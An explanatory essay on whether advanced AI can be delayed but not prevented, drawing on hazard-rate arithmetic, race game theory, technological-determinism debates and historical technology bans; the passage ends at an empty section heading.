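# Can transformative AI or a technological singularity be delayed but not prevented?

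## What is the difference between delaying advanced AI and preventing it?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. A technological singularity is the point at which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress so fast that earlier models of the future no longer work. Since the 1990s, many writers have held that bad luck, shortages or laws might postpone such events but could not stop them. Others reply that societies have given up powerful technologies before, or that a long enough delay can become permanent. The disagreement is partly about facts. It also arises because the phrase "delayed but not prevented" combines several claims, and because a long delay and a successful prevention look much the same while they last.

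### The terms

The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy coined the term "transformative AI". In its *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky used the term for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because this definition leaves a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed test. A system would probably qualify if it could do everything human scientists do in developing another epoch-making technology, or if it could take over the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 at roughly the cost of human labor. AI-based surveillance or weapons would also count if they caused a change of that size.

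In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser complained that most people who encounter the definition imagine something much smaller than it describes. To correct them, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. These measures changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) judged that AI's effects at the time, including mass surveillance, fell far short of the standard for transformative AI.

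Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, which is a stricter standard than transformative AI. AI could be transformative without being superintelligent. One of Karnofsky's examples is a system that lacks many human abilities but can read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments well enough to speed up science enormously. "Advanced AI" covers both where the difference does not matter.

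In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good described how AI could lead to a singularity. He imagined a machine that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion," a feedback loop in which each round of improvement is faster than the last.

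The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, quoted Good's passage and gave the name "Singularity" to the point at which greater-than-human intelligence means "our old models must be discarded". He thought that large computer networks, very close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the human brain might also produce such intelligence. Stopping AI would therefore not be enough to prevent a singularity in Vinge's sense. Transformative AI could arrive without a singularity following it.

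### What the slogan claims

The statement "Advanced AI can be delayed but not prevented" combines three claims: that advanced AI is possible, that obstacles can postpone it, and that no obstacle can prevent it permanently. People who reject the statement may reject only one of these claims, so it is important to identify which one.

Vinge left open whether the Singularity is possible, though he is often remembered as a prophet of its inevitability. His 1993 essay mentions the arguments of Roger Penrose and John Searle against machine minds. It also describes a 1992 workshop where most participants expected computer hardware to match the brain within ten to forty years, while a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed. If the minority was right, the hardware of the day might have been ten orders of magnitude short, and Vinge thought that progress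 could then level off before anything "woke up". He later gave a talk on that prospect, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007). But the 1993 essay rules out the case in which advanced AI is possible and people succeed in doing without it. Vinge argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because competitors would always have a reason to build what others forbade.

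Hardly anyone disputes that obstacles can delay a technology. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) formulated the stronger claim that they can only delay it, which he called the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological work does not effectively cease. Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How someone pours the sand affects where the piles rise first and how fast, but the box eventually fills if the pouring continues.

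Bostrom acknowledges that this could be false in two ways. A technology might be physically possible but so difficult that no amount of effort would ever produce it. Or people might keep developing other technologies indefinitely but never develop this one, even though they could. A permanent, successful ban on advanced AI would be an example of the second.

People who repeat Bostrom's conjecture often omit two qualifications. It applies only while research continues, so a civilization that collapses before it builds advanced AI is not a counterexample. It also concerns capabilities rather than their use, and Bostrom notes that people may obtain a capability and never use it. This distinction matters for transformative AI because Karnofsky's basic definition depends on what AI does to the world. A society that knew how to build such systems but never used them would fit the conjecture and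 would still have prevented the transformation.

### Delay and prevention as hazard rates

Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with waiting times, can make "eventually" and "for good" precise. Its basic quantity is the hazard rate, written h, which is the chance that an event, such as a patient's relapse or a machine's breakdown, happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. For advanced AI, the hazard rate might rise as research speeds up, or fall when funding runs out or a law takes effect.

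In a short stretch of time dt, the chance of getting through without the event is about 1 − h·dt. Multiplying these chances over all the stretches from now until time T gives exp(−∫h dt), the probability that the event has still not happened by T. The chance that it has happened is therefore

P(arrival by T) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵀ h(t) dt),

a standard result that *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) sets out in the same form. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate. At a few percent a year the difference is negligible: a rate of 0.05 means a 4.9% chance within one year.)

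The integral is the accumulated hazard. If it grows without limit, the exponential term shrinks to zero and advanced AI is certain to arrive eventually. If it levels off at a finite total H, the probability that advanced AI never arrives is exp(−H). *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021), a review of the statistics of extreme old age, states the same condition and uses the term "cure fraction" for this probability, after the patients who never relapse. An obstacle delays advanced AI if it lowers the hazard but leaves the total unbounded, and prevents it, wholly or in part, if it keeps the total finite.

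Some invented numbers make this concrete. None of them is an estimate.

Suppose the hazard is a constant 5% a year. The median arrival time, when the chance of arrival reaches one half, is then ln 2 / 0.05, or about 14 years. If a lasting shortage of chips halves the hazard to 2.5%, the median moves to about 28 years. The chance of arrival within a century falls from 99% to 92%, but the chance given unlimited time remains 100%, so the shortage only delays arrival.

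Suppose instead that the hazard starts at 5% and shrinks by 10% a year, perhaps because a treaty keeps tightening, so that h = 0.05·e^(−0.1t). The accumulated hazard over the whole future is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, the same as ten years at the starting rate. The chance that advanced AI ever arrives is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39%. The chance that it never arrives is about 61%, even though the hazard never reaches zero and the technology remains possible. *Survival Strategies* (2008) applies the same arithmetic to surviving forever: a constant yearly risk makes the end certain, but if the risk falls fast enough, the total risk over an infinite future can be no more than that of two and a half years at the original rate.

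If the yearly chance of developing advanced AI falls too slowly, its arrival is delayed but still certain, even if that chance approaches zero. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) includes an example. It forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human, by treating each year since 1956 as a trial that might have succeeded. In one version, the chance of success is 1/300 in the first year and 1/(300 + n) after n years of failure. These chances shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so AGI is certain to arrive eventually in this model, with a 50% chance within about 300 years of effort and 97% within 10,000. A treaty that lowered the yearly chance of advanced AI in the same pattern would only delay it.

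The last example adds a second hazard. Medical statisticians speak of competing risks when one event rules out another, as *Estimating restricted mean survival time and expected life-years lost* explains for cancer patients who may die of something else first. If the hazard of advanced AI is 0.5% a year and the hazard of a collapse that permanently ends all technological development is 0.2% a year, one of the two will eventually happen. The probability that AI comes first is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.2), or about 71%.

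| Hazard of advanced AI | Arrived within 20 years | Within 100 years | Ever |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant 5% a year | 63% | 99% | 100% |
| Constant 2.5% a year | 39% | 92% | 100% |
| 5% a year, shrinking by 10% a year | 35% | 39% | 39% |
| 0.5% a year, beside a 0.2% risk of collapse | 9% | 36% | 71% |

Whether a slowdown only delays AI or might also prevent it depends partly on what else could go wrong in the meantime, such as a collapse. With a 0.2% risk of collapse, halving the hazard rate for AI's arrival again, from 0.5% to 0.25%, lowers the chance that AI ever arrives from 71% to 56%, because there is more time for a collapse to happen first. Without that risk, the same halving would only delay AI. The effect is small when AI is close. With the same risk of collapse, halving the rate from 5% to 2.5% lowers the chance of arrival from 96% to 93%.

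Technical, economic and social barriers affect the hazard differently. A technical barrier is a limit in nature or in human knowledge, such as a shortage of electricity or a missing idea, and it prevents advanced AI only if no amount of effort can get around it. Economic barriers, such as a lack of investors or paying customers, keep the hazard low as long as the technology costs more to build or adopt than it returns. Social barriers, such as laws, treaties and taboos, work only while people choose to uphold them.

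### Telling "never" from "not yet"

Anyone living through these scenarios would have trouble telling which one they were in. Over the first twenty years, the chance of arrival is 39% under the constant 2.5% hazard, which makes arrival certain eventually, and 35% under the shrinking 5% hazard, which means advanced AI probably never arrives. If an observer considers the two equally likely at the start and then sees twenty years pass without advanced AI, Bayes' rule implies that their confidence in the shrinking hazard should rise from 50% to 52%.

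A full century of waiting would raise the observer's probability for the shrinking hazard to 88%, but this is evidence only against a delay of that particular strength. If the alternative had been a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, a century without AI would have been likelier under the delay (90%) than under the shrinking hazard (61%), and the observer should have shifted toward delay. However long the wait, a low enough constant hazard could account for it.

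Cancer researchers face a version of this problem when they use "cure models", which divide patients into those who will never relapse and those who have not relapsed yet. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that the data can separate the two groups only if the study runs past the latest time at which a patient would relapse. In a shorter study the groups cannot be told apart, and *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) warns that researchers may then overestimate the share of patients who are cured.

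Mudunkotuwa and colleagues illustrate the point with a leukemia trial. Over seven years of follow-up, the survival curve flattens, with no new events for more than a year at the end. If the same data are cut off after one year, the curve is still falling and shows no plateau. Doctors commonly regard leukemia patients who survive five years as cured, but that is a convention based on long experience with many patients. With advanced AI there is only one history to observe, so there is no survival curve that could flatten. And if the hazard is constant, there is no date by which advanced AI must have arrived, so no follow-up is long enough to distinguish prevention from delay.

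Davidson's calculations suggest that the failure to develop AGI by 2020 was strong evidence that it is impossible only for someone who had expected quick success. His basic models all imply that AGI comes eventually if research inputs keep growing, so the possibility that it never comes must be assigned its own probability. If that probability was 20% in 1956, 64 years without AGI raise it to between 21% and 29% for first-year chances of success from 1/1000 to 1/100, and to 67% for a first-year chance of 1/10.

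The prediction that advanced AI will arrive by 2030 can be checked at the start of 2031, provided people agree on what would count. They may not. In July 2026, for example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that the singularity had already begun. The claim that advanced AI cannot be prevented is harder to test, because even if a ban has held for fifty years, it could still fail later. Bostrom's conjecture is harder still to refute. It applies only if research continues, so even a permanent end to research would not prove it wrong. Only research that went on forever without producing the capability would.

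The arrival of advanced AI would not prove that it had been inevitable either. Under the shrinking hazard, it arrives 39% of the time, even though prevention is the more likely outcome. A single working system would refute the opposite prediction, that advanced AI will never come, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. In the meantime, people can check whether a particular obstacle lowered the hazard, and for how long.

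## Why have so many writers held that advanced AI cannot be prevented?

Writers who hold that advanced AI cannot be prevented give four main reasons: if one side forbids a technology, its rivals will build it; too many routes lead to advanced AI for anyone to block them all; research that goes on long enough will find everything there is to find; and nobody chooses the order in which inventions arrive. Writers tend to treat these as one argument, but they rest on quite different premises, and the last two are much less convincing without the first.

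### Competition

Vinge granted his opponents a great deal. He imagined that every government understood the danger of superhuman intelligence and was "in deadly fear of it", and he still expected the work to go on, because each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. More capable AI gives its owner an advantage over competitors who lack it.
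2. No prohibition binds every competitor.
3. Anyone who obeys a prohibition therefore loses ground to someone who does not.
4. So if advanced AI is possible, somebody will build it.

Vinge gives reasons for the first premise but only asserts the second, writing that forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

A simple game illustrates the incentives. Two equally capable states each choose whether to build advanced AI. A state scores 4 if only it has advanced AI, 3 if neither does, 2 if both do, and 1 if only its rival does. These numbers are invented. The table shows one state's scores, and its rival is scored the same way.

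| | AI is safe, rival refrains | AI is safe, rival builds | 50% risk that AI kills everyone, rival refrains | 50% risk, rival builds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refrain | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Build | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

If AI is safe, each state does better by building, whether its rival refrains (4 rather than 3) or builds (2 rather than 1). Both therefore build and score 2, although each would have scored 3 if both had refrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the situation Vinge had in mind.

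Now suppose both states believe that advanced AI has an even chance of killing everyone, whoever builds it. Death scores 0, so every outcome in which either state builds is worth half as much. If the rival refrains, refraining now scores higher than building, 3 to 2. If the rival builds, building still scores higher, 1 to 0.5, because a state that may die anyway would rather have its share of the prize if it survives. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which each side will hold back if it expects the other to, but not otherwise.

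With these scores, and a probability p that advanced AI is fatal, mutual restraint becomes stable once 3 > 4(1 − p), or p is above 25%. A state unsure of its rival should refrain if the chance that the rival refrains is greater than (1 − p)/(3p). It therefore needs 78% confidence that its rival will refrain if the risk of death is 30%, 33% confidence if the risk is 50%, and 4% if the risk is 90%. A state that regards defeat as no better than death needs more confidence, for example 50% rather than 33% when the risk of death is 50%.

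So a shared belief that the race is fatal to its winner undermines Vinge's conclusion. He never considers this, although he lists human extinction among the possible results. But one capable competitor that thinks AI is safe is enough to restore his argument. That competitor will build, and a frightened state that knows this does better to build as well, unless it is certain that AI is fatal. Vinge also expected that any rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would make it less able, so competitors would favor the dangerous version. If he is right, racing raises p for everyone.

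The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent. Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, retold its history in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay for Wired (2000). The physicists worried at first that an atomic explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. A revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million, far too low to change anyone's choice in a game like the one above, and they went ahead with the test. Joy was more struck that the work continued after Germany surrendered. Fear of a German bomb had started the project, and some of the physicists wanted to stop once that threat was gone, but Robert Oppenheimer argued for continuing. Joy attributed this to momentum. A project may therefore keep going without competition, at least for a few months.

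Joy's counterexample is the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. He reports the reasoning that such weapons are hard to create but easy to copy, so by developing them the United States would have been arming terrorists and rogue states against itself. It therefore had no reason to race other countries to develop them.

### Many routes

Joy wanted to extend that kind of restraint to genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics, which he feared because their products might copy themselves. His policy, which he called relinquishment, would limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He knew it would be harder than controlling nuclear weapons. Nuclear work divides fairly well into civilian and military uses, and tests leave radioactivity that others can measure, whereas companies worldwide were pursuing the new technologies for profit. He thought verification would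 be a difficult problem "but not an unsolvable" one, if scientists reported violations and companies accepted inspections.

Six months later the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise + Peril*, answered that giving up whole fields was hopeless. He argued that nanotechnology is the result of a general trend toward smaller devices, which many groups are following for unrelated reasons, so there is no single project to cancel. He also argued that abandoning technological progress would be "economic suicide for individuals, companies and nations". He concluded that a broad ban would only drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on it. People associate this view with an image of progress as water running around stones in a stream. QuotesLyfe, a quotation website, credits the image to Kurzweil without a date or source. The quotation there is about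 ethical debates over biological technologies, which supposedly had not held up any of those technologies for even a week.

The two men disagreed less than this suggests. Kurzweil accepted what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. He endorsed a proposed guideline against building machines that can replicate in the natural environment, and he liked a design in which tiny robots would have to fetch their copying instructions from a secure central server. Both thought that people could decline to build particular technologies, but they disagreed about how broad those technologies could be.

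Vinge had made the same argument in 1993, citing the variety of routes to superhuman intelligence as a further reason for confidence that it would come. But the number of routes matters less than whether they are independent. Suppose each route has a 90% chance of being blocked. If four routes are independent, the chance of blocking them all is 0.9⁴, or 66%. Vinge's four are not, because by his own account the first three (computers, networks, and close links between people and machines) all depend on better computer hardware. If one hardware barrier blocks those three together, the chance of blocking all four rises to 0.9², or 81%. The remaining route, biological improvement of the brain, would not produce AI, so it does not support the narrower claim that advanced AI cannot be prevented.

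Kurzweil's remark about underground work also proves less than he wanted. He wrote that development there would continue "unimpeded by ethics or regulation", but developers would still have to hide, recruit in secret and do without ordinary investors. Secret work might go on for decades without growing large enough to produce the technology. The strength of his argument therefore depends on whether advanced AI requires work on a larger scale than secrecy allows, which is a technical question.

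Joy and Kurzweil argued about whether people could stop the development of molecular assemblers, machines that build things atom by atom, but the more immediate obstacle was that nobody knew how to build them. Joy thought the breakthrough was quite likely within twenty years. Those years passed without it, even though nobody had banned the research.

### Completion

Bostrom's technological completion conjecture holds that continued research eventually yields every important capability. It leads to a similar conclusion without referring to rivals. The argument is that advanced AI is such a capability and research will not stop, so advanced AI will come.

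The condition about research is a small concession to anyone who favors a ban on AI, because it exempts only worlds in which science and technology as a whole come to a halt. A world that outlaws AI research but continues work on medicine, materials and computer chips is not exempt, so if the conjecture is true, its ban will eventually fail.

In Bostrom's analogy, research effort is sand poured into a box of possible technologies, and people choose where to pour it. If they avoid one corner, it fills only when sand slides in from nearby piles. In the same way, a technology that nobody pursues directly would arrive only through progress in related fields.

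Something like this sliding does happen, because progress in permitted fields can make forbidden work cheaper. If building advanced AI costs $100 billion today and unrelated research halves the cost every five years, the price will be about $100 million after fifty years and about $100,000 after a century. Inspectors who once had to watch a few governments would have to watch every company, and eventually every enthusiast with some savings. That seems to be the best case for the conjecture, but it makes the conjecture a claim about how far costs fall rather than a general law. If the price never drops below $10 billion, there will be few possible violators. Research on permitted technologies could also make violators easier to catch.

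The condition that research never cease may also be too weak. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) reports an estimate by economists that research productivity, the progress made per unit of research effort, may be halving about every 13 years. If that continued indefinitely while effort stayed constant, all future research would add up to 13/ln 2, or about 19 years of progress at the present rate. Many possible technologies would then remain undeveloped even though research never ceased. To develop them, effort would have to keep growing about as fast as productivity fell. AI that does research might supply that growth, but relying on it would assume a good part of what the argument is meant to prove.

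### Convergence

The boldest recent version of the claim comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. They argue that people can put up barriers, but these "will only delay the inevitable". This is a strong form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a largely fixed course whatever people choose.

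Their first premise is that inventions depend on earlier inventions. Nobody could make a telescope before somebody had learned to grind lenses. The second is that once the prerequisites exist, the invention follows quickly, whoever makes it. The third is that societies with no contact with each other arrive at the same solutions. They conclude that civilizations discover a "tech tree" rather than design one, and that AI able to replace human workers entirely is further along that tree.

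Barnett and colleagues support the second premise with cases of simultaneous discovery. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain ran their first jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On February 14, 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray submitted patent office filings for nearly identical telephones; Bell's was the fifth filing of the day and Gray's the thirty-ninth. Barnett and colleagues also quote the sociologist Robert K. Merton, who considered independent multiple discovery "the dominant pattern" in science and thought that discoveries made only once needed explaining. Their AI example is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022. They infer from Nvidia's revenues that enough computing power to train such a model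 first became available around 2020.

These cases do show that individual inventors are replaceable. If Hall had become a lawyer, the world would have had cheap aluminum at about the same time. But the cases don't show that it was impossible for everyone to abstain together, because nobody was trying to. Hall and Héroult both wanted to make aluminum, and no government tried to stop them.

Records of simultaneous discovery also have a selection effect, because they leave out the discoveries that nobody made. Suppose the number of people who independently make each possible discovery in some period follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with an average of m. The share of possible discoveries that nobody makes is then e^(−m). If half of the discoveries that people do make have more than one discoverer, m is about 1.26 and people miss 28% of possible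 discoveries. If 80% do, m is about 2.7 and people miss 7%. Simultaneous discovery can therefore be common even when people miss some possible discoveries. More importantly, m depends on how many people are trying, and a ban would change that number.

The third premise has fared worse. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, Luke Drago disputes the essay's claim that separate civilizations all developed the wheel. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, even though the Maya built paved causeways, one more than sixty miles long. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable animals to pull carts, but Drago answers that people can push carts too. His other examples include a Greek mechanical computer of the second century BC, which had no equal until at least the fourteenth century, and Roman concrete, whose recipe was lost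 for nearly two thousand years.

These cases are good evidence against a fixed timetable but weaker evidence against inevitability, since all of these technologies did eventually spread, if only after conquest or a very long wait. Drago anticipates this answer and says it makes the theory unfalsifiable, because any missing technology can be treated as one that hasn't arrived yet. He also notes that Barnett and colleagues narrow their claim. They first say that technologies appear almost spontaneously when conditions allow, but when they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, they claim only that people cannot forgo a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. They accept that cloning looks like a genuine counterexample, which they explain by saying that its benefits would take many decades to appear and that it has been feasible for only about one generation.

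The narrower claim is more plausible, and it would be testable if someone specified in advance how large an advantage has to be. Otherwise, as Drago complains, anyone can decide afterward that an abandoned technology was never decisive. The failed restrictions that Barnett and colleagues list are also imperfect evidence. Catholic monarchies licensed printing presses, Britain banned exports of industrial machinery, and the United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. In each case some governments tried to hold back a technology that others were free to use, so these failures are much better evidence about governments acting alone than about what all the major powers could do if they agreed.

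Drago's main positive example is renewable energy. Governments and investors paid for solar and wind power until it could compete with fossil fuels on cost. He wants the same for AI that assists workers instead of replacing them, which is what his company, Workshop Labs, builds. But making this kind of AI competitive does not stop anyone from building AI that replaces workers. Barnett and colleagues would argue that fully autonomous systems will eventually outcompete it because they don't need a person to work with them, and Drago admits he cannot guarantee otherwise.

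Not every critic rejects determinism. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose writer accepts the label "technodeterminist", points out that plenty of water is not at the bottom of the sea, and some of it has been frozen for more than a million years. The Amish have kept out of much of modern life despite every incentive to join it. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about can matter a great deal. Britain was always going to lose its empire, according to this writer, but Canada left it gradually and peacefully, while the partition of India displaced millions of people. The essay is an effective reply to the Mechanize founders' advice to hurry. Even if advanced AI is coming anyway, it does not follow that it should come sooner, because a slower arrival leaves more time to prepare. A related objection, summarized in *human agency at stake*, is that a few people and moments have outsized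 effects on history, so technological paths diverge instead of converging. This seems right about when and how technologies arrive, but it is less clear that those people and moments ever determine whether a technology arrives at all.

When societies converge, competition is a more convincing explanation than the available technology, since lenses make telescopes possible but do not make anyone build one. Societies that pass up a useful technology risk losing wars and markets to societies that adopt it, so over long periods the adopters are the ones left. That would explain why determinism looks right across centuries and continents but wrong to historians who study particular cases and find people arguing and choosing. It also fits one of Drago's own counterexamples. He says large parts of Africa, Asia and the Americas never developed states because they lacked the kind of competition that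 produced them elsewhere. If competition does explain convergence, then convergence adds little to Vinge's argument. Societies should converge where rivals press hard on each other, but not where they are isolated or manage to agree.

### Reading the future from the past

None of these arguments is really about how AI works. Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, conclude that people who disagree about whether AI will inevitably transform society mostly differ over how to read the history of technology. Vinge said in 1983 that the singularity was more certain than the process that would cause it. Others extrapolated from trends. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams used the doubling rate of coal extraction to predict that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

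Kurzweil's later defense of inevitability is more careful. He accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-curve, but argues that a new and steeper curve always takes over, so technology as a whole keeps accelerating. His most persistent critic, Theodore Modis, thinks the whole sequence is itself an S-curve that will flatten out. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when it will do so. The early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, so past data cannot show who is right. Modis expected internet use to level off at around 72%, but in the United States it has passed 90%.

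The evidence leaves open whether advanced AI is inevitable, but Fisher and Severini warn that believing it is pushes competitors to build it first. In the game above, a state that sees an even chance of disaster and thinks its rival is 50% likely to hold back should not build. If it comes to believe that advanced AI is inevitable, and so puts the chance of the rival holding back at only 20%, it should build, although nothing about the technology has changed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings held in 2023 and 2024, found legislators relying on the idea of inevitability. William Dally of Nvidia told the senators that the "AI genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Richard Blumenthal treated attempts to pause AI as unfeasible because the technology was coming regardless.

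Drago suspects a motive behind claims that AI is inevitable. The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs, and he asks why anyone would need to recruit for the inevitable. This is a little unfair, since a company can believe that something is bound to happen and still want it to happen sooner, or want to be the one that profits. But people who sell a technology have an interest in convincing others that resistance is pointless, which is a reason to look hard at their premises.

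### "Hard to stop" and "it will come"

Competition and the variety of routes to advanced AI are reasons to think it is hard to stop, because a ban in one country or scruples at one company would probably achieve little. Simultaneous discovery suggests the same about one researcher's refusal to work on it. Only the completion conjecture is a claim that advanced AI will come, and the best reasons to believe it, rivalry between states and falling costs, repeat the earlier arguments.

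The difficulty of stopping advanced AI makes its eventual arrival certain only if the pressure to build it never lets up. A worldwide ban with a constant 1% chance of failing each year is certain to fail eventually, but the chance may not stay constant. Vinge's argument gives a reason to expect pressure for as long as there are independent rivals, at least one of whom thinks advanced AI is worth building, but it doesn't show that there always will be. If the rivals merged, or if all of them came to believe that whoever built it would die too, the yearly risk could shrink fast enough for the ban to have a real chance of lasting forever.

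The distinction matters less if advanced AI is close. At a hazard rate of 20% a year, it has an 86% chance of arriving within ten years. Reaching that figure requires only the claim that rivals will go on competing for another decade, which is much weaker than a theory about the long run of history.

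## Have societies ever given up a powerful technology for good?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, looked for every large-scale ban on a technology in the past 1,000 years. His post *The Futility of Prohibition* (2006), on the blog The Technium, reports about 40 cases in which a nation, a religious group or a whole culture officially forbade a specific technology. The longest bans came from centuries when technology changed slowly. By his count, Japan outlawed guns for one century, Italy outlawed silk reeling for two, and Ming China gave up ocean-going exploration ships for three. Few others lasted as long, and he concluded that "prohibitions are in effect postponements".

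Kelly also plotted how long each ban lasted against the year it began, and reported that bans have become shorter. He argues this is because inventions now go out of date faster, so bans on them do too. But he plotted only bans that had already ended, which excluded any ban still working when he wrote, however old it was.

### Counting only the bans that ended

Suppose ten countries each banned a technology in 1956. Four dropped their bans after 5, 10, 15 and 30 years, and the other six were still enforcing theirs in 2006. This invented example shows how much the omission can matter.

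| | Ended bans only | All ten bans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share that ended by 2006 | 100% | 40% |
| Average duration by 2006 | 15 years | 36 years so far |
| Endings per year of enforcement | 4 in 60, or 6.7% | 4 in 360, or 1.1% |

If a ban has the same chance of ending each year, its estimated average length is 15 years based only on the bans that have ended, and 90 years based on all ten.

The omission can also make bans seem to get shorter over time. If every ban, whenever it began, had a 1% chance of ending each year, bans that began in 1506 and had ended by 2006 would have lasted about 97 years on average. The average would be about 23 years for bans that began in 1956 and about 10 for those that began in 1986, because a ban from 1986 appears on the chart only if it ended within twenty years. Kelly may be right that bans have become shorter, but his chart would slope downward even if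 they hadn't.

Adding the surviving bans would remove the impression that all bans end, but it would not prove him wrong, since those bans could still fail.

A better argument in Kelly's post is that a technology banned in one place thrives in another and eventually comes back. Japan is the clearest case. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a review of Noel Perrin's book on the subject, reports that Perrin drew the opposite lesson, that the Japanese had shown people can control technology. But the review also says that when Commodore Perry's American ships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers saw that they could not defend the country with medieval weapons, and they rearmed.

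Early modern Japan never banned guns completely, which may be why writers disagree about whether the ban lasted one century or two and a half. A Japanese government history, MLIT's *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, describes tight restrictions on making and owning guns, while gunsmiths kept supplying the shogunate, the military government, and farmers kept guns to drive animals off their crops. Historians also dispute whether the government suppressed guns or peace made them less useful. The blogger lupusyonderboy (2021), in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, quotes Alexander Astroth's view that the shogunate deliberately ended innovation in firearms. If Astroth is right, a government held back a decisive military technology for about two centuries, but only while no foreign power challenged it.

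### Temptations that people resisted

Kelly's definition requires an official ban, so it misses technologies that people avoided without one. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, set up the *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* to collect such cases. It covers cases in which someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would not have directly affected them. Jeffrey Heninger wrote three case studies for the project under the title *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023).

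| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What held it back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | Opposition from climate scientists and environmental groups |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Billions to tens of billions of dollars and thousands to tens of thousands of lives a year | Referendums, phase-outs and costly safety rules |
| Vaccine challenge trials, for COVID-19 | Trillions of dollars and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives in total | Ethics review boards |

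One proposed form of geoengineering is to spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. Heninger puts the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the possible benefit. Until 2006, a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 papers a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments between 2010 and early 2023, but neither went ahead. Governments will not use geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, and its opponents block the experiments that might provide that evidence.

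It is less clear that anyone has resisted a strong temptation to use geoengineering. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, a companion essay on all three cases, finds it unsurprising that no country has used it yet, because the costs of warming are still fairly low and the method would work within months or years. A government can wait until it needs the technology. The lack of research is more striking. Policy is also unsettled, and Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) describes the European Union's approach as mixed.

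In a vaccine challenge trial, doctors vaccinate volunteers and then expose them to the disease, which shows much sooner whether the vaccine works. AI Impacts estimates that such trials could have brought COVID-19 vaccines forward by two months, saving the United States $0.8–1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. A cruder method, which compares deaths before and after vaccination began, gives 20,000 lives. About 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part, but researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

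Heninger blames the incentives of the review boards, which Congress created in 1974 after a series of abusive experiments. A board is criticized for approving a disastrous study but hardly ever for blocking a lifesaving one. This kind of restraint can last because the people who decide don't share in the gains. But it delayed challenge trials without preventing them, and boards have approved dozens, including some for malaria and cholera.

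A larger problem with all three cases, according to the companion essay, is that the benefits were mostly spread across the public. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but Heninger estimates the net gain to a large country at around $10 billion a year. The cases are therefore good evidence that people will pass up large benefits to humanity, but weaker evidence that they will do so when the benefits would go to them.

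### Restraint that leaves few traces

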